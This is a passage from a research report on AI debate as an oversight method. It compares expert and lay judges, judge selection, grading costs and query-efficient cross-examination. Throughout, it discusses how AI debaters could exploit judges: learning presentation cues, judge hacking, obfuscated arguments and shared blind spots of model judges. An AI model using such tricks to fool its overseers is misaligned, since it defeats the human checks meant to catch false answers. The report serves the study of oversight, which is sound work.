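| Trained expert | 2 | 0.175 | 88.0% | 86.1% |

On questions that experts understand, expertise raises accuracy much more than training does. Training hardly changes accuracy when the cue is as likely to help the truth as to hurt it, so a trial that measured only accuracy could make training look useless. Training helps when the false side has the better presentation, by 4.4 points for a layperson but only 2.2 for an expert. Knowledge therefore partly substitutes for training in this respect, except on questions that the expert finds hard.

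Judges' knowledge can't replace training in shaping what debaters learn, because only a lower *b* makes polish less worthwhile relative to explanation. If training halved *b*, polish would be the better choice only if a unit of it took less than 17.5% of the effort of a unit of explanation, instead of less than 35%.

Expertise might also lower *b*, as it seems to have done for the lawyers who ignored the politics of the water containers, but it doesn't always. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which physicians, like untrained patients, changed their preferences between equivalent treatments depending on whether the description gave survival rates or death rates. The assumption that training halves *b* is also optimistic, because the games reduced overall bias by 24–35% after two or three months, and that was for other biases.

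The evidence therefore weakly favours treating expertise and training as complements. Two remedies that each work can still overlap. In the second year of the forecasting tournament, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, so teamwork provided some of the same benefit as training. No trial has tested whether expertise and training against rhetoric overlap in the same way.

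Such a trial would need trained and untrained groups of both specialists and laypeople, and would have to be large. If expertise cuts the cue effect from 8.6 points to 4.3, and training halves what is left, the difference to detect among specialists is about 2.2 points. Detecting it would take more than 10,000 verdicts per group, by the same calculation that gave 2,600 per group for a difference of 4.3 points. Using questions that specialists find hard would make the effect larger, so the trial could be smaller.

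### Selecting judges by testing them

The Good Judgment Project suggests a third option: choosing judges by how well they judge. An organisation could give candidates debates with known answers, vary which side has the rhetorical cues, and keep the people who are both accurate and hard to sway. This would be a practical way to look for Irving and Askell's "superjudges", and it would also screen out a structural engineer who knows the subject well but always believes the more confident speaker.

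Questionnaires are unlikely to be an adequate substitute for trials in selecting judges. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes research by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter in which people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. But among the French pupils, questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance.

Resistance to rhetoric is harder to measure in one person than in a group. Suppose candidates' true cue effects average 8.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and candidates are right about 65% of the time. In a test of 50 debates, each person's measured cue effect would have a standard error of about 6.7 points. The tenth of candidates who seemed most resistant would average about −5 points on the test, as if rhetoric put them off, but their true average would be about 5. If each candidate judged 400 debates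 instead, the top tenth's true average would be about 2.6. A short test could remove the most easily swayed candidates, but it would not find many who are nearly immune.

Tests also need questions with known answers, which are likely to be easier than the questions people want debate for. Forecasters didn't have this problem, because the answers to their questions eventually became known. A partial solution is to use questions that specialists have recently settled and that candidates could not have looked up, so that candidates face the same difficulty the specialists did.

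Candidates could pass such a test and still be vulnerable to cues it did not include. Training has the same limitation, since people can practise only against tricks somebody has already noticed. Both would work better with debates written by AI systems trained against earlier judges, and with new tests whenever the debaters' style changed.

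## Records of expert grading and what it costs

AI developers and researchers already ask experts to compare large numbers of AI answers. Records of this work include the experts' choices, how long they took and roughly what their time cost. Nobody argues for either answer in these comparisons, so they aren't debates, and the records mostly don't identify the correct answer.

### What professionals choose

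For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their past work into tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced it.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and experts made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time. But experts swayed by the same layout would also agree, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

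Formatting affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more thoroughly, especially the layout, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The new instructions also eliminated black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

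Many of these errors were real faults. An expert is right to reject a report full of black squares, because an accountant couldn't send it to a client. The 5-point gain also doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because the instructions told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct as well.

A lost comparison is weak evidence of how serious the fault was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. The experts rated it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, about 3% of the time, but their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work to the person's.

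### Researchers and irrelevant citations

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask a question about the scientific literature, read two AI answers and vote for the better one. The site collected 20,832 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Both answers to a question drew on the same set of papers. The site removed bold text and bullet points, which took away some of the usual presentation cues.

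Zhao and colleagues estimated how much other features helped an answer win, and compared the results with those from Search Arena, a similar site for general questions. The figures below are in log-odds, and a positive number means the feature helped.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
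| Citations that don't support the claim | −0.154 | 0.27 |

A coefficient of 0.141 turns an even chance of winning into about 53.5%, and one of 0.33 turns it into 58%.

A citation that doesn't support the claim is a presentation cue, since it looks like evidence but isn't. Search Arena's users rewarded such citations almost as much as supporting ones, whereas SciArena's researchers marked them down. This fits the other evidence that specialists resist a cue when they can check it. But the comparison is loose because the two sites had different questions and models. The language model used to classify which of SciArena's citations supported the text may also have made mistakes.

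When the researchers judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time, but two researchers from closely related fields agreed only 82% of the time. Random changes of mind would account for about 6 of those 18 points of disagreement, so most of it seems to come from lasting differences between people. Asking a second expert would therefore help much more than asking the same one again. The researchers' consistency doesn't show that they resisted rhetoric, since someone who always prefers the longer answer is also consistent.

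Zhao and colleagues also checked 150 votes by members of the wider research community. They didn't know the subject well enough to assess 17 of them. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable and 9% wrong.

The researchers reviewed 200 votes comparing the model o3 with other leading models to see why it did so well. They credited it with fuller explanations of the papers it cited, but also with more professional terminology and a clearer structure. Professional terminology can make an answer more precise or only make it sound expert, and the votes don't show which happened here.

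### Doctors in a hurry

In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and cast 1,571 votes comparing two AI answers. They gave written reasons for only 153 of those votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. According to the abstract, clarity of presentation also came ahead of accuracy, but the detailed results put accuracy second.

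This doesn't mean that doctors care more about detail than truth, because when both answers are correct, they have to choose between them on detail or clarity. Doctors also gave their most thorough explanations when they commented on accuracy. One pointed out that an answer had invented a feature of a microscope image.

Bold text had a large effect, with a coefficient of 0.631 (95% interval 0.297 to 1.008). An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of the time instead of 50%. More lists made an answer less likely to win. Length had no significant effect once the analysis included the other features, though its interval (−0.073 to 0.322) includes the effect found in SciArena.

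Some of the apparent effect of bold text could come from better content, because a writer who has identified the important points can put them in bold. But the voting times suggest that many doctors relied on what they could see quickly. The median vote took 55 seconds. Winning answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and losing ones 3,804, so a pair ran to about 1,300 words, which takes about five minutes to read. The typical voter can't have read both answers in full, unless the doctors did most of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen.

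These doctors may have known enough to check the answers, but many of them apparently didn't take the time. Theories of persuasion predict that superficial cues matter more in these conditions. By contrast, the professionals in GDPval took over an hour per comparison.

### When a preference becomes an error

A preference for clear layout is an error only when it overrides correctness. If two answers recommend the same safe dose of a drug, a doctor can reasonably choose the one that is easier to read, but choosing the clearer answer could harm a patient if the dose it recommends is dangerous.

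The records can't show how often this happens, because they don't pair a correct, plain answer with a wrong, well-presented one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might favour answers that are persuasive but incorrect. The voting data don't measure how often a doctor would pick the correct answer if both had the same formatting, but suppose it is 88% of the time. If the wrong answer then gained enough bold text to shift the log-odds by 0.631 in its favour, that figure would fall to 80%.

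Wu and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their ranking of models hardly changed when they adjusted for style, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after. This is good evidence that the ranking is sound, but not that individual votes are. If most of the models use bold text about equally often, its effects largely cancel in the ranking, even if it changes the outcome of many individual comparisons. Its effect on those comparisons would be enough for a debater to learn to use more of it.

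The existing platforms have the experts and software to measure this by swapping the formatting between answers that researchers know to be right or wrong.

### What expert time costs

The GPQA dataset gives an early indication of how much better experts do than skilled non-experts. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average.

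The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the writers meant these to be too hard for non-experts. Still, the gap shows that extra time can't always make up for laypeople's lack of knowledge.

Recent prices come mainly from Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and grade AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. Fortune also reported that Mercor's listed jobs paid from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's home page gives an average of $90 an hour and a total of more than $4 million a day. Mercor's advertisement for an *Expert Model Trainer* offers $50 to $140 an hour for people such as lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates.

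The buyer pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, a private research company, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. An expert paid $90 an hour would therefore cost the buyer about $129 to $150.

The table below gives the cost of 20,000 verdicts under different assumptions. The basic case compares an expert who takes an hour at $100 with a layperson who takes 15 minutes at $18 an hour. The lay wage may be too low, since Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at $31, though that average includes some specialists.

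| Judge | Time per verdict | Cost per hour | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 15 minutes | $18 | 5,000 | $90,000 |
| Layperson on the average trainer's wage | 15 minutes | $31 | 5,000 | $155,000 |
| Expert as quick as the median MedArena voter | 55 seconds | $100 | 306 | $31,000 |
| Expert as quick as the layperson | 15 minutes | $100 | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| Expert | 1 hour | $100 | 20,000 | $2,000,000 |
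| Expert reviewing a GDPval task for the first time | 109 minutes | $100 | 36,333 | $3,633,000 |

In the basic comparison, an expert verdict costs $100 and a lay verdict costs $4.50, so the expert verdict costs about 22 times as much. The expert's hourly rate is 5.6 times as high and the expert takes four times as long, so time contributes almost as much to the difference as pay does. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a 109-minute review costs only $86, but they used the median wage for each occupation and say that their experts would probably cost more.

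An expert who votes in 55 seconds costs less than a layperson who takes 15 minutes, but has almost no time to check anything.

A large AI company could probably afford $2 million, which is about what Mercor claimed to pay experts in one day. Finding enough experts might be harder. If only 50 specialists in the world could judge a certain kind of debate, each would have to spend 400 hours judging, or ten full-time weeks.

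An organisation could buy 21 lay verdicts for the price of one expert verdict and take the majority. In the log-odds model used earlier, a layperson is right 67.9% of the time when the cue is on the true side and 51.2% when it is on the false side. If 21 such people make mistakes independently, apart from their shared response to the cue, their majority is right about 96% and 54% of the time. The majority is more accurate than one layperson in both cases, but its cue effect is 21 points instead of 8, because voting magnifies the mistakes that people share. For about the same money, the model's expert would be right 91% and 84% of the time on a familiar question.

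### Using fewer expert hours

Experts don't have to judge every debate in full. Each plan below covers 20,000 debates, with experts paid $100 an hour and lay verdicts costing $4.50 each.

| Plan | Expert hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge every debate for an hour | 20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Laypeople judge every debate, and experts judge the 10% where they would help most | 2,000 | $290,000 |
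| Laypeople judge every debate, and experts check a random 2% | 400 | $130,000 |
| Experts spend 10 minutes on the final disputed step of every debate | 3,333 | $333,000 |
| Experts judge 2,000 debates, which then train a reward model | 2,000 | $200,000 plus computing |

An expert is worth hiring for a debate when the gain in accuracy multiplied by the value of a correct verdict exceeds the extra cost, which is $95.50 here. If an expert is right 88% of the time and a layperson 60%, a correct verdict must be worth more than about $341. If the question is so easy that the expert is only two percentage points more accurate, the threshold rises to $4,775. If the question is so hard that the expert does no better than a layperson, hiring the expert isn't worth the extra cost, however valuable a correct verdict is.

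The value of a correct verdict is hard to estimate because verdicts affect later debates. Correcting a mistake that debaters have learned to exploit could prevent thousands of others, while correcting a random one improves only a single reward. Valuing each verdict separately would therefore undervalue experts when judge hacking is the main worry.

The organisation also needs to predict how much an expert would help before paying for one. Disagreement among laypeople is a sign that a debate is difficult, but if they all respond to the same cue, they may agree on the wrong answer, and nobody will call the expert.

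Checking a random sample of debates avoids this problem. If experts check 400 debates and disagree with the lay verdict in 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. A new trick that appears in 1% of debates would have a 98% chance of appearing in the sample, although an expert would still have to recognise it. The experts should not see the lay verdict first, since the Greek teachers' experiment suggests that even an obviously wrong mark can influence someone who is supposed to correct it.

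Randomly checking 2% of debates helps estimate the error rate in the other 98%, but it doesn't correct those errors. It also does little to discourage a dishonest debater unless the penalty is very large. Suppose a dishonest trick always wins with lay judges, and an expert who checks the debate always catches it. The trick still has a positive expected reward unless the penalty is at least 49 times the reward for winning. Penalties that large and rare could make training unstable, so it may be better to use the checks to find weaknesses in the protocol and then change it.

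### Asking only about the disputed step

Debate can reduce the expert's work by narrowing a long argument to one disagreement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this can go using *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The judge may inspect the original input and anything the debaters have written. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

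Their main technique is called cross-examination, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks Alice's result for that step against the two values it depends on.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, either one of her steps is wrong or her last step contradicts her claim, so an honest Bob can always point to a flaw. If every step is right, a dishonest Bob can only point to a step that passes the check.

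If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge then reads three more bits, for the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this saving extends to every problem that debate can settle efficiently, and for each one the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They also show that the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has at most 2^*q* possible places to look, so if the answer could depend on any of a million input bits, the judge has to read about 20.

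According to the paper, a million-bit input needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But that is close to the minimum, and harder problems can need a constant multiple of it. For example, cross-examination takes up to 43 queries for a calculation with a trillion steps, which is still far less work than reading the whole calculation.

Twenty of the 23 queries only tell the judge where to look, and checking the step itself is trivial, so the 23 queries do not amount to 23 expert judgments. In a real debate, an expert could need an hour to check one step, such as whether a crack in a bridge is old. The plan in the table assumes ten minutes, which is a guess.

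The theory also assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who checks each step perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, and tests with real language models, among the open problems. A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely. This is closer to limiting how much of an expert's time is used. But if rewording a question changes the expert's answer, the two wordings would count as different questions with different answers in this model. Asking fewer questions doesn't make the answers less sensitive to wording.

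Errors also matter more when one step decides the debate. An expert who is right about 90% of such steps would decide at most about 90% of these debates for the right reason. Some of the savings could pay for more experts. Three such experts spending ten minutes each would cost $50, half the price of one expert hour. If their errors are independent, their majority would be right 97% of the time.

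Sometimes the honest debater can't find the faulty step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a false claim so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. After a wrong guess, the expert would spend ten minutes confirming a sound step, and the dishonest debater would win.

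Irving and colleagues point out that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. They suggest that a debater could summarise the evidence for the judge, but the judge might need to understand probability to check whether the summary combines it correctly. They also warn that some arguments will rely on concepts the judge can't understand. An expert should have less trouble with this than a layperson, so it may be worth paying experts to decide the final step even when laypeople could follow the rest.

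### Models that imitate expert graders

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5, similar to a reward model, that compared finished work as their professionals did. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The five-point gap is small on average, but the grader agreed least with experts about work by OpenAI's most capable models, possibly because language models tend to favour their own writing. Agreement was higher for both the grader and the experts when they judged weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a person's. Debate training would increasingly produce the strong outputs on which the grader was least reliable, and debaters could search for arguments that it overrates. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

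When Zhao and colleagues tested how well models predict researchers' votes, the best model, o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time. The two figures come from different samples of votes, but the gap is large. A researcher's vote can be wrong, so o3 could have been right in some of the disagreements.

### Knowledgeable models under pressure

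Another way to save money is to use a knowledgeable language model as the judge, without trying to imitate particular experts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tests whether such judges stick to their verdicts when challenged. It covers nine leading models from four companies and 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is harmful or whether an AI wrote a passage.

Each model first gave a verdict without pressure. The researchers then challenged the verdict for ten turns, whether or not it was right. In most conditions they used prepared challenges, but in one, another language model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far. The table shows how many yes-or-no verdicts had changed.

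| Challenge | Changed after one turn | Changed after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| A language model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 25–71% for prepared challenges and 62–91% for the adaptive persuader. They appear to be averages for particular tasks. The adaptive figure may also count a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded.

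The false claim about other reviewers is purely a presentation cue, since it adds no evidence, yet after one turn it changed more verdicts than a counterargument did. Only 2–9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a question or altered it in ways that shouldn't matter. A model that is stable on those simple tests may still be easy to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable on them, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

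On the tasks with known answers, 56–63% of the verdict changes under prepared challenges went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those with the adaptive persuader. The judges may have changed correct verdicts about as readily as incorrect ones, so these figures don't necessarily show that false arguments were more convincing than true ones. A judge who was right 70% of the time and changed verdicts at random would also make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction. Randomly changing half its verdicts would still lower its accuracy from 70% to 50%.

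These results probably overstate the problem for debate. The researchers chose borderline cases. On a more typical sample for one task, prepared challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader did just as well. The pressure also came from only one side, as in consultancy, whereas a second debater could have defended the original verdict. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that LLM judges have had mixed results even in two-sided debates.

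*Jagged Judges* shows that a model's general knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance to pressure. It doesn't show that human experts would resist better, because no people took the same test. The tasks also didn't include medicine or mathematics, where knowledge might give a judge firmer reasons to keep a correct verdict.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are less susceptible to cues. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12–15% of verdicts by several much stronger MiniMax models. A measure of bias caused by adding meaningless padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Across eight judges, accuracy and sensitivity to order were correlated at −0.96. People who replace laypeople with experts hope for the same pattern, but these results come from one set of questions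 and don't show that knowledge caused the improvement.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting among model judges did not dependably improve results because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Mixing models from different companies did not fix this by itself. The paper's statistical model represents shared errors by letting the probability of a correct vote vary between questions. In that model, if each judge is right 75% of the time and any two judges' errors have a correlation of one third, the majority would be right only 82% of the time, even with an unlimited number of judges. If the errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right.

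Model judges may be more useful for deciding which debates need an expert. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts were more likely to change on questions where the nine models had disagreed before any pressure. This disagreement predicted changes better than asking one model repeatedly or reversing the order of the arguments. An organisation could let models decide the debates on which they agree and pay experts to decide the rest. But debaters trained against those models would learn tricks that fool all of them, and experts would never see the debates where this happened. Experts should therefore also judge a random sample of the debates on which the models agree.
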